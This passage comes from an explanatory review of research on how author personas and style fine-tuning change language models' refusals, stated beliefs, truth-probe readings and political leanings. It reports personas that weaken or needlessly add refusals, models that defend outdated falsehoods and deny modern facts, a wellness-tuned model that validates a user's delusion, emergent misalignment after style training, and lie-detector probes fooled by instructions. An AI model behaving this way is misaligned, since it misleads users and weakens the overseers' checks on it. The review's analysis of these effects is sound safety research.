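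Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task mattered more. Their count of refusals also included replies to the effect that the model was an AI with no opinions or lacked the context to judge. In such replies the model declines only the role or the task, so a tester who counts them as safety refusals will wrongly conclude that the model's safety limits have tightened.

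### A list of topics or a moral outlook

Whether imitating an author's style should affect a model's refusals depends on what the model learned when its developers trained it to refuse. It could have learned a list of forbidden topics, such as threats and weapons, or the outlook of someone who refuses because they don't want people to get hurt. The outlook requires less memorization and covers more cases, including requests unlike any in the training examples. It also fits Marks and colleagues' view that post-training selects a character.

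If refusals come from the assistant's outlook, replacing that outlook with an author's should shift the refusals toward the author's morals. This could make a model stricter. Tolstoy rejected both violence and courts, so a model that had taken on his outlook should still refuse to threaten the boy, but it might also refuse to help the neighbour write a statement to the police. The Italian poet Filippo Marinetti glorified war in his *Futurist Manifesto* (1909), so a model with his outlook might allow the threat. The table compares these predictions with two alternatives: that fixed rules about topics survive any imitation, and that any strong persona weakens refusals, whatever its morals.

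| Request and author imitated | Assistant default | Author's outlook takes over | Topic rules survive | Any persona weakens refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter, Tolstoy | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Complies more often |
| Statement to the police, Tolstoy | Helps | May refuse | Helps | Helps |
| Threatening letter, Marinetti | Refuses | May comply | Refuses | Complies more often |

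Most experiments on refusals resemble the Marinetti row, because researchers choose villains or ask for hateful text. When refusals drop in these experiments, researchers can't tell whether the model took on the persona's morals or only became less careful. Unusual literary form can also weaken refusals by itself, so a tester should compare authors who write in similar forms but disagree about violence.

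Several findings fit the outlook account. In 2023, ChatGPT almost always agreed to say something bad when asked to speak as "a bad person" and rarely did when asked to speak as "a good person". Kim and colleagues' models gave almost no misaligned replies when they adopted the personas of harmless historical figures. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models were sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. This fits a character with different priorities better than a general loss of caution, although a model confused by its role might make the same errors.

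Other findings are harder to explain as the model adopting a persona's values. Businesspeople have no distinctive view on insulting strangers, yet a businessperson persona made ChatGPT four times as likely to do so. In Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study, the "black" and "white" personas provoked the most false refusals, at 15% and 12% on average, while Christian and atheist personas stayed near 5%. Since a person's religion is a better guide to their morals than their race is, models that refuse more when a prompt mentions race seem to be reacting to a sensitive topic.

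Both mechanisms may operate in the same model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided writing bioweapon instructions even outside the Assistant's voice in a test by Marks and colleagues. An author's outlook might then change refusals that require moral judgement, such as whether to help with a harsh letter, but not refusals of the most dangerous requests.

Even when a persona affects refusals, the model may not have adopted the persona's judgement about what is wrong. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that, in two small open models, the active persona affected whether a refusal reached the output more than whether the model had internally registered a reason to refuse. If larger models work similarly, one that wrote the threatening letter as Marinetti could still represent the request as harmful, so its compliance alone wouldn't show that it shared his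 view of violence.

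## Do factual claims change, and does the model represent them as true?

A person with a high fever who asks a model for advice in Tolstoy's style could get a false answer for two reasons. Imitating the style may make the model worse at answering questions in general, so that it would also get capital cities wrong. Or the model may repeat something Tolstoy believed, such as that doctors are useless. Both are cases of value import, but only the second reflects Tolstoy's views.

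The pattern of wrong answers can help a tester tell whether errors come from the imitation itself or from the author's beliefs. Errors from the imitation should turn up on any subject, while the author's beliefs should cause errors only where the author or the period was wrong, and those errors should all be in the same direction.

Even a persona with sound beliefs can make a model less accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical exam questions. Prompting Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practising physician lowered its accuracy from 48.0% to 26.5%, and three other models had similar drops. Physicians know more medicine than most people, so these errors can't have come from the persona's beliefs. The prompt assigned a role rather than an author's style, but an author's name might also lower accuracy.

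### Steering a model towards Shakespeare

The most direct evidence that stylising causes errors comes from Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*. They steered the internal representations of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, a small and now old open model, towards Shakespeare's English and towards the Chinese of the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They didn't ask for the style in the prompt, so their results don't show whether asking for Shakespearean prose would also cause errors.

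The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. One steered version of the model named Sweden as the country with the most Nobel laureates. Another, asked which birds can add as well as humans, wrote that some birds learn arithmetic, "as they which do dwell in colleges or academies". The Nobel error cannot reflect Shakespeare's views, because the prize began in 1901. Shen and colleagues call the problem "stylization-induced truthfulness collapse".

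To steer a model towards a style, researchers need a direction for that style. In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the style data that Shen and colleagues used. They collected answers in the target style and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in ordinary modern language without changing its meaning. They also had GPT-4 rewrite ordinary answers in the target style. If the two versions of an answer differ only in style, subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction for that style. But Ma and colleagues define style to include personality, emotion and historical period, so their direction may capture more than word choice.

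Shen and colleagues found a truth direction in the same way, by subtracting the activations for false answers from those for true ones. They did this separately for each attention head, one of many small units in each layer that gather information from earlier words. They trained one classifier on each head to recognise the style and another to recognise true answers, then kept the heads where each classifier worked best. Some heads were among the best for both style and truth.

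They measured the cosine similarity between the style and truth directions to find out whether the two interfere with each other in a head. A push towards the style leaves the model's position on the truth direction unchanged if the similarity is 0, and moves the model towards false answers if it is negative. Style and truth directions from different heads were nearly unrelated. Within a single head, the similarity was further from zero in heads on both the style and truth lists than in the rest. The reported p-value of 0.0011 is too small for the reported t-statistic of 2.71, though the difference would normally still count as significant. The comparison used absolute values, so it shows that the directions overlap but not that the style pushes towards falsehood.

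For the heads that carry both style and truth, the researchers removed the style from the truth direction:

T′ = T (I − V Vᵀ)

Each row of T is a truth difference, each column of V is a main style direction, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The formula subtracts from each truth difference the part that lies along the style directions, so that the remainder is orthogonal (at right angles) to them. The method, StyliTruth, then pushes the model along the style directions and the corrected truth directions together.

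Suppose a head has only two activations, with a style direction of (1, 0) and a truth direction of (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is −0.6, so pushing the head 5 units towards the style also moves it 3 units towards falsehood. Pushing it 3 units along the truth direction would cancel this error but reduce the style from 5 units to 3.2. After the projection, the truth direction is (0, 1). The style push still causes the same error, but moving 3.75 units along the new truth direction cancels it and leaves the style at 5.

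Shen and colleagues don't report a score for the unsteered model, so "before" here means other steering methods. They compared StyliTruth with five other steering methods, three of which are in the table. The remaining two scored between 8% and 29% for truth. A classifier judged whether the answers were in the target style, and a language model judged whether they were both truthful and informative.

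| Method | Shakespeare: in style | Shakespeare: truthful and informative | *Red Chamber*: in style | *Red Chamber*: truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Steer | 39% | 24% | 8% | 60% |
| ITI | 99% | 19% | 98% | 10% |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 98% | 33% | 99% | 31% |
| StyliTruth | 98% | 39% | 91% | 50% |

StyliTruth improves on Ma and colleagues' method substantially in Chinese but only slightly in English. Every truth score is a multiple of 1/72, so the test probably had 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth got 36 right in Chinese, compared with 22 for Ma and colleagues' method, and 28 compared with 24 in English.

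A further experiment in Chinese supports the explanation that style and truth share some heads. When the researchers left out the projection, the truth score fell from 50% to 32%. But it fell to 20% when they kept the projection and stopped adjusting the steering strength for each word. Much of the drop may therefore come from steering too crudely, regardless of the direction.

In Chinese, LLM Steer hardly changed the style and scored 60%, which is a rough estimate of how the model scores unsteered. In English, its prose was much less Shakespearean than that of Ma and colleagues' method, but it still got more answers wrong, so a stronger style doesn't always mean more errors.

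Some of the answers are barely English, and one contains the word "mighthaphappehappe". The answer about birds, which is the paper's main example of an untruthful reply, opens with "N neth erst been documented". This looks like a garbled "never", which would make the opening claim true. StyliTruth also had an advantage because its truth direction came from the same benchmark as the test questions. The study shows that steering towards a style can damage a model's answers, and it gives a plausible mechanism, but it provides no evidence that the model had adopted Shakespeare's view of the world.

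### Fifteen people with outdated beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for errors that a persona would have made. For each of their 15 historical personas, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted. An example for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Claude also wrote 120 "era-false" statements for each persona on similar topics, which the person would have known to be false. Since both kinds are false, a model that has merely become less accurate should treat them alike. A model that has taken on the persona's outlook should be more likely to treat the era-believed ones as true.

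The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways:

- A system prompt stated the person's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- In-context samples supplied up to 32 biographical questions and answers, following Berczi and colleagues' method.
- Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers per persona, which Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- Character training began with a short description of the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description over its own out-of-character answers, then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

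For comparison, they also tested a model with no historical persona that showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow flawed examples.

All four methods specify a person, either directly or through biographical facts, and the two kinds of trained model still had the persona's system prompt during testing. The study is therefore closest to asking a model to "answer as Tolstoy would". The fine-tuning data was also Claude's imitation of Darwin rather than Darwin's own prose.

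### Reading a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe takes the activations at the end of a statement, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. This raw score has no natural unit, so the researchers rescaled it:

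calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On this scale, 0 is the score of an average false statement and 1 is the score of an average true one. Suppose false statements have an average raw score of −2 and true ones an average of 6. A statement with a raw score of 0 is a quarter of the way from −2 to 6, so its calibrated score is 0.25. If training raises its raw score to 0.4, its calibrated score becomes 0.30, a lift of 0.05. A calibrated score of 0.5 means that the statement is halfway between the two averages, not that the model is 50% sure it is true.

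The researchers paired the probe with two tests of behaviour. In the challenge test, they presented a false claim as something the model had just said, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the first model defended the claim, took it back, hedged or became incoherent. In the other test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

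| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe result | Defended false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning produced a convincing character that abandoned most of its outdated beliefs under mild pressure. The fine-tuned model answered as the right person in 98% of its replies to questions about identity, so it had learned the role, but it often retracted a claim while still speaking in character. On the calibrated scale, outdated statements believed in the persona's time scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements accepted in that time.

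With character training, the persona's errors persisted much more strongly. The model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. None of the lighter methods produced a matching internal change, since they didn't specifically lower probe scores for truths that the person's era rejected. A developer who wanted a Victorian naturalist for a museum could therefore get quite different behaviour from two training methods that both produce a fluent Victorian character.

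The three probe results measure slightly different things. For persona fine-tuning, 0.05 is the rise in the score of era-believed statements. For character training, 0.124 is how much further those statements moved than era-false ones. For emergent misalignment, 0.28 is the rise for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, and the 56% covers 13 categories of false claim, including claims about ordinary facts. The misaligned model often defended even those ordinary falsehoods, so part of its score reflects a general reluctance to back down. The table broadly supports ranking persona fine-tuning below the other two, but 0.28 doesn't represent a little over twice as much belief as 0.124.

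A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, gave similar results. It defended 17% of era-believed claims after persona fine-tuning and 42% after character training. The probe results were 0.04 and 0.089, respectively.

### Protected, but not raised

Models that had only a prompt or in-context samples defended claims that people of the era believed even less often than the fine-tuned models did. However, their probe scores fell for every kind of statement, true or false, and fell least for falsehoods the persona would have believed. The table shows these changes in raw, uncalibrated units, so they aren't comparable with the lifts above.

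| Kind of statement | System prompt | 32 samples | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple truths of any period | −2.38 | −3.26 | −2.55 |
| True, and accepted at the time | −1.61 | −1.84 | −1.00 |
| False, and rejected at the time | −1.88 | −1.38 | −1.67 |
| False, but believed at the time | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.07 |

Sturgeon and colleagues say that the personas "protect" era-believed falsehoods, meaning that the scores of these falsehoods drop less, not that they rise. They attach little importance to the overall drop because formatting a statement as a chat message shifts all the scores. That is reasonable, but it allows another reading. If the overall drop is only an effect of formatting, the relative scores matter more, and the scores of the era-believed falsehoods moved closer to those of the truths.

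The behavioural tests show the same selectivity. The persona-fine-tuned model defended 65% of true claims that were accepted in the persona's time, 14% of false claims that were accepted then, and only 0.5% of false claims that were not. If fine-tuning had merely made the model inaccurate, we would expect it to defend both kinds of false claim at similar rates.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from the particular person. On Llama, the gap between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.88 with 32 facts about the right persona, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts about no one in particular. So facts about the other personas produced about three quarters of the effect. This resembles the prediction that a style without a name brings in the average views of the people who write that way. But on Qwen 3 8B, the gap was positive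 only with the right person's facts, so the pattern may be specific to Llama.

### What the probes detect

A probe trained on true and false statements will pick up anything that usually separates them. True statements tend to be more plausible, fit the surrounding text better, and match what developers have trained the model to say. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to plausibility or coherence, and they use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour.

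The researchers checked whether the probe had only learned to detect what the persona would say. They trained a separate classifier to tell era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95% of the time. The direction it used had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the model represents "someone in that period believed this" separately from "this is true". They also checked whether fine-tuning had changed the meaning of the activations and left the probe out of date. Probes retrained on the persona-fine-tuned models pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

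They also compared each statement's probe score with the models' behaviour. Persona-fine-tuned models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe, and about 27% of claims that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The probe evidently measures something that affects how firmly a model defends a claim.

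These results don't rule out that the probe partly tracks plausibility. The two kinds of falsehood get similar scores before the model takes on a persona, so era-believed statements aren't simply more plausible to begin with. But a conversation with Darwin makes a sentence about the aether more likely to come next, and a probe that partly tracked likelihood would then show protection even if what the model represents as true about physics had not changed.

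The result for character training depends heavily on which probe is used. At layer 56, a late layer, the gap between era-believed and era-false statements was 0.201 with a retrained probe, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction on a recalibrated scale. The gap was positive each time, and 61% of the gap remained after the researchers removed the direction that separates the two kinds of statement. Character training seems to have changed how the model represents these claims, but the size of the change is uncertain.

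The probe's reliability also depends on the layer. The researchers trained it on plain text and applied it to chat messages. On Llama, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. The 0.124 figure for character training, the comparison of biographies and the raw changes in the table all come from layer 30. The results from layer 56 are more reliable. At that layer, the protection gap was 0.86 raw units for system prompts and 0.46 for in-context samples.

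Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such probes on falsehoods that models had generated themselves. They point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, so it is unclear whether the model would ever have produced them. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's side of the conversation made little difference, but the model still had not generated them.

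Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models 15 personas who deny established facts, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. They collected 8,916 short answers, half from the personas and half from the default assistant. In the harder test, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

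A probe of the kind Sturgeon and colleagues used scored only 0.607 on Llama 3.3 70B. It was at layer 18, well before the layer where they found that their own probe worked on chat messages, so its low score is a stronger reason to doubt their results from layer 30 than those from layer 56.

Three further tests showed what could distort the probes' results. In the first, earlier examples rewarded wrong answers, which made wrong answers more likely. In the second, the prompt described a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. In the third, the prompt demanded an answer in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The plain-text probe scored 0.982 on the first test, 0.621 on the second and 0.070 on the third, where it almost always rated the wrong answer in the requested brackets as truer. This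 is a serious problem for studying personas, because a model in character is following an instruction when it says something false.

The researchers then trained a new probe whose examples included questions where the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 in the harder test, and between 0.983 and 0.998 for each of the five historical personas. So when Llama answers as a medieval physician that bleeding strengthens a feverish patient, its activations still contain the information that this is false. The new probe gives better evidence than the original that prompting changes what a model says more than what it represents.

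The new probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it when choosing its words. The probe was also less reliable for characters from well-known fiction. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about a richly described fictional world may be hard to separate from facts about the real one. A novelist's invented world might cause the same difficulty.

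### Longer conversations

The persona studies used short exchanges, and a longer conversation can have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B with a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally declares itself a god. They used a probe trained to stay accurate even when a user announces "opposite day" and demands wrong answers.

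By the end of the conversation, the probe scored false answers about chakras as true and true ones as false, and the model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78% to 0%. On general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, and the probe still worked. A long chat about medicine with an imitation of Tolstoy might therefore distort how the model represents medical claims but not geographical ones.

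Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations reorganise to suit whatever role it is playing, and they don't conclude that its beliefs changed. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The scores moved much less when the model had only written a science-fiction story on a similar theme. Writing a Tolstoy story may therefore affect a model's later answers less than speaking as Tolstoy for an hour, although nobody has tested this with an author's style.

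### Why the reader can still be misled

The person with the fever sees the model's answer but not its activations. If the model writes in Tolstoy's voice that medicine has never cured anyone, that answer is equally dangerous whether or not a probe would show that the model represents the claim as false. For this reason, Von Klinski and colleagues count a persona's falsehood as a lie even when it fits the character perfectly.

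Asking "Are you sure?" would often help with a persona-fine-tuned model, which defended only 14% of its outdated claims, but it would help much less after character training. The model's reply is also hard to interpret, because the persona-fine-tuned model failed to defend about a third of the true claims too. And a person has to doubt the original answer before they think of challenging it.

*Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can write as people of a given period, warns that students who ask a model to speak for the past have no easy way to tell accuracy from caricature. *TimeCapsule* (2026) argues that a modern model can imitate the style of a Victorian worldview but can't set aside its modern knowledge, and describes a model trained only on texts up to 1875 as an alternative. Another benchmark, *CHARM* (2026), checks whether a historical character knows about modern things,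 the opposite of stating a falsehood that people of the era believed.

Old-fashioned prose can also make a modern mistake sound like a period belief. When Shen and colleagues asked their repaired Shakespearean model what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth, it answered with a "Verily" that they generally believed it was flat. In fact, medieval scholars knew the Earth was round, and so did Shakespeare's contemporaries, since Francis Drake had sailed around it when Shakespeare was a boy. The idea that medieval scholars believed in a flat Earth is a popular modern myth, so a reader who took the answer for an Elizabethan opinion would be wrong about both periods.

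## What happens when a model is trained on a style instead of being prompted with it?

When a user asks for Tolstoy's prose, the answer sounds like Tolstoy because the user asked for it, so the assistant is still the most likely writer. In fine-tuning, the model often sees only questions paired with answers in a certain voice, and nothing explains why the answers sound that way. If the author-inference account is right, training on these answers may make the model more like a person who talks that way, and the change should then appear on subjects the examples never mentioned. To test whether the voice alone has this effect, researchers need two sets of answers with the same content in different styles.

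### The same facts in a wellness voice

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, came close to this with 100 questions about food safety. They had Claude Opus 4 answer each question three times, once in a plain scientific tone, once in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", and once with outright pseudoscience. The first two sets of answers were accurate. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, without any instruction describing the voice, and then asked each copy about other topics. Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The table shows the original model's scores and how much each kind of training changed them.

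| Topic | Original model | Plain tone, accurate | Wellness tone, accurate | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.46 | +0.77 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
| Neutral control questions | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Fine-tuning on accurate food-safety advice made the model much more credulous when the advice was in a wellness voice, and slightly less credulous when it was in a plain tone. Neither fine-tuning in general nor the subject of food safety can explain this difference, because both models shared them. But the scores probably reflect the voice as well as the beliefs. Scores on the neutral questions shifted more than half as much as scores on the health questions, and the largest shift was on architecture, where there is little to be credulous about.

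In a second test, which depends less on how the replies sound, the researchers wrote 40 messages in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how firmly it pushed back. The original model scored 0.74, the plain-tone model 0.82, the wellness model 0.58 and the pseudoscience model 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake. The wellness model's reply began, "I hear how genuinely distressed you feel", and called the wish to take decisive action understandable.

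The gap of 0.24 between the two accurate models is large, but training data without a wellness voice also lowered pushback against delusions. Graham and colleagues trained a model on right-leaning business advice in the voice of a financial analyst, and it scored 0.51.

The two accurate sets also differ in more than tone. On a question about bacterial growth, the plain answer cites growth equations and names particular bacteria, while the wellness answer describes how the speaker checks the fridge with a thermometer and composts any food left out for over two hours. Both give sound advice, but the wellness answer appeals to personal habit instead of evidence. A model trained on such answers may learn that personal experience is a good enough reason to believe something, which would help explain why it went along with deluded users.

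### Warmth and swearing

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran a larger test with a better control in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the models factual and medical questions.

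The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have increased errors, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than with training.

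However, people who want to comfort a sad friend often avoid contradicting them, so a model that learns to sound warm may also learn to put comfort before accuracy. Swearing is a narrower change than warmth, because it can be added to a sentence without altering what the sentence claims. This idea motivated a 2025 experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*.

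Its author collected answers to requests such as "tell me about" a Wikipedia topic, and had a model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. The rewriting model and a second model screened out rewrites that insulted the reader or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the swearing answers and another on the plain ones. Both copies then answered open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for, and a judge model rated how well each answer fitted human values.

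The judge gave many of the swearing model's answers very low ratings. The author read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found only 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 more that were selfish but not malicious. Most of the rest were rude or strange. One answer to a bored user scored 0 out of 100, although it only asked crudely what the user was bored with and offered to help. The model trained on plain answers produced no malicious replies, so training on swearing did have some harmful effect, but the ratings made this effect look much larger than it was.

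The author thought all the answers suited "the type of person who swears a lot". Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. Encyclopedia answers with added swear words contain no arguments for these policies, so the model seems to have picked up the values from vocabulary alone. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one small model and one person's reading of the answers, with relatives checking ten of the judgements.

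The judges' bias against swearing matters for other studies of style too. The author had noticed the first judge marking down harmless profanity, so they switched to another model and told it to ignore tone. On 500 answers from the training data, the new judge was still biased against swearing, though less so. Graham and colleagues had three other models rescore their main results, and the scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 or more. But judges can agree because they share a bias, so a test of a very distinctive style also needs human readers or questions with fixed answer options.

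### Political shifts from economics answers

Graham and colleagues used both kinds of scoring in their experiments on politics. They had Claude answer 200 technical economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. All the answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. They then trained GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and measured how far its average political lean moved on unrelated topics, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

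The researchers use "breadth" to mean the range of topics on which the model's answers shift. Training on the left-leaning answers moved the model leftward by 0.17 to 0.25 on all ten of their main unrelated topics, which included criminal justice, health and pre-1900 history. Training on the right-leaning answers moved it rightward by about 0.2 on average. The model's answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

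Because these datasets differ in their arguments, they show that training a model on opinions about one subject shifts its opinions on others, but not that style itself does. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers rewrote each economics answer in ordinary chatbot language and kept every argument. The shifts measured by the judge were then smaller on most topics. Author inference could explain this, since an opinion in the assistant's usual voice is weaker evidence that someone else is speaking.

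The questionnaires complicate that explanation. The researchers gave the models the Political Compass Test, on which negative scores mean left or libertarian. They also used American opinion polls to check whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democrats (positive scores) or Republicans (negative scores).

| Training data | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Opinion polls |
|---|---|---|---|
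| None | −8.38 | −8.10 | +0.047 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | −4.00 | −6.62 | +0.008 |
| Right-leaning economics, assistant tone | +1.38 | −5.95 | −0.002 |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | −3.50 | −5.74 | +0.034 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | −10.00 | −9.49 | +0.072 |
| Left-leaning economics, assistant tone | −8.75 | −8.15 | +0.073 |

On the Compass, training on right-leaning answers in an assistant tone moved the model further right than training on the same arguments in academic prose. Left-leaning answers showed the opposite pattern. In the polls, tone made almost no difference. An assistant tone may therefore make a model express its new politics less strongly in free text without reducing the underlying change.

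Training on the balanced answers moved the model about as far right on the Compass as training on the right-leaning ones did. Much of that shift must come from something the two datasets share, perhaps the standard economic concepts or the textbook prose. A tester who compared the right-leaning model only with the original would have wrongly attributed the whole shift to the opinions. The same problem would arise with Tolstoy, because a model trained on his books might change simply because they are nineteenth-century novels.

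The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. It moved 0.04 to the right after training on right-leaning answers and 0.09 to the left after training on left-leaning answers. But training on balanced answers moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning answers did. Training on accurate wellness answers had no detectable effect on Gemma's position on this political scale.

Graham and colleagues also retrained GPT-4.1 on an equal mixture of economics answers and ordinary assistant answers about programming and everyday tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten topics, while the right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two. The researchers suggest that the original model's leftward lean made the rightward change easier to dilute. If so, mixing in ordinary answers would reduce an author's influence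 more when the author's views oppose the model's original lean than when they exaggerate it.

### The same examples in a prompt

To compare training with prompting, the researchers put five examples from a training set into the original model's system prompt. They call the difference between the trained and prompted models' shifts "amplification". The table gives average shifts. In the first three rows, negative means rightward and positive means leftward. In the last row, positive means more credulous.

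| Examples | Same topic, prompted | Same topic, trained | Other topics, prompted | Other topics, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | about −0.2 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | +0.24 | about +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Snobbish praise of classical music | 0.00 | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Food safety in a wellness voice | +0.10 | +0.48 | +0.15 | +0.40 |

Graham and colleagues conclude that training shifts a model in the same direction as prompting, but further. That fits the results for the left-leaning and wellness examples well. But five right-leaning examples in a prompt hardly moved the model outside economics, and they moved it slightly left on criminal justice. The classical-music examples moved the prompted model left but the trained model very slightly right. Putting a few examples in a prompt is an easy way to check for unwanted shifts before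 training, but finding none doesn't mean that training is safe.

The prompt also favored the author-inference account, because it presented the examples as the model's own earlier answers and included an instruction to continue with the same style, perspective and values on every topic. A user who pasted in five passages and asked only for the style would probably see a smaller shift.

When the researchers instead used a persona prompt, such as one describing an economist who emphasises market efficiency, the model's tone changed strongly but its politics changed less consistently. On unrelated subjects, it sounded like an academic economist but did not express the views in the training examples. A described persona can apparently change a model's voice without changing its outlook much, as the separate-control account predicts. The training examples may have had more effect because they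 contained judgements as well as a voice.

### Tastes as clues to character

An author's prose also reveals their tastes. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers about music that expressed a preference either for country or for hip-hop, pop and indie. The model trained on the country answers scored +3.38 and +6.10 on the two axes of the Political Compass, in the opposite quadrant from the original model. On a German questionnaire that matches people to political parties, its answers most closely matched the positions of the far-right AfD. The training answers didn't mention politics, but they weren't purely about music either. One recommended children's songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which is a moral judgement presented as a musical one.

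Training on the snobbish classical-music answers had less consistent effects. The trained model lectured like a reactionary professor on some taboo subjects but moved left on the environment. A snobbish professor could belong to either party, so the voice indicates a social type more clearly than it indicates political views. The same is probably true of many literary styles.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), training on an even weaker cue, favourite sports teams, didn't produce the expected politics. Terry trained one copy of an open Qwen model to name teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, predicting that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies answered political questions differently from the original model, but their answers were similar to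 each other and had no clear political lean. When asked to explain unusual answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The training answers were only team names, so they trained the models to state opinions but included very little information about the kind of person who held them.

Woodruff (2025) noticed that models with emergent misalignment tended to like things most people dislike. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports the reverse experiment, in which Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas. After this training, 15.9% of the model's answers to standard open-ended questions were misaligned.

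Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment. Training on unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when Woodruff made the answers longer, with more explanation, or expressed the preferences mildly. These results rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that training on any strong opinions makes a model misbehave. They also held for an open Qwen model.

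It is less clear what the model inferred from the tastes. One reader of Woodruff's post pointed out that a person who says with a smirk that they like a terrible band is trying to provoke, while someone who admits it with embarrassment is only being honest. The model may have taken on the provocateur's character, and nobody had tried the embarrassed version. Another reader asked whether the model had become evil or had merely learned to say unpopular things, some of which are evil. Similarly, a model trained to imitate a contrarian essayist might become malicious, or it might only disagree with everyone.

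### Emergent misalignment and persona features

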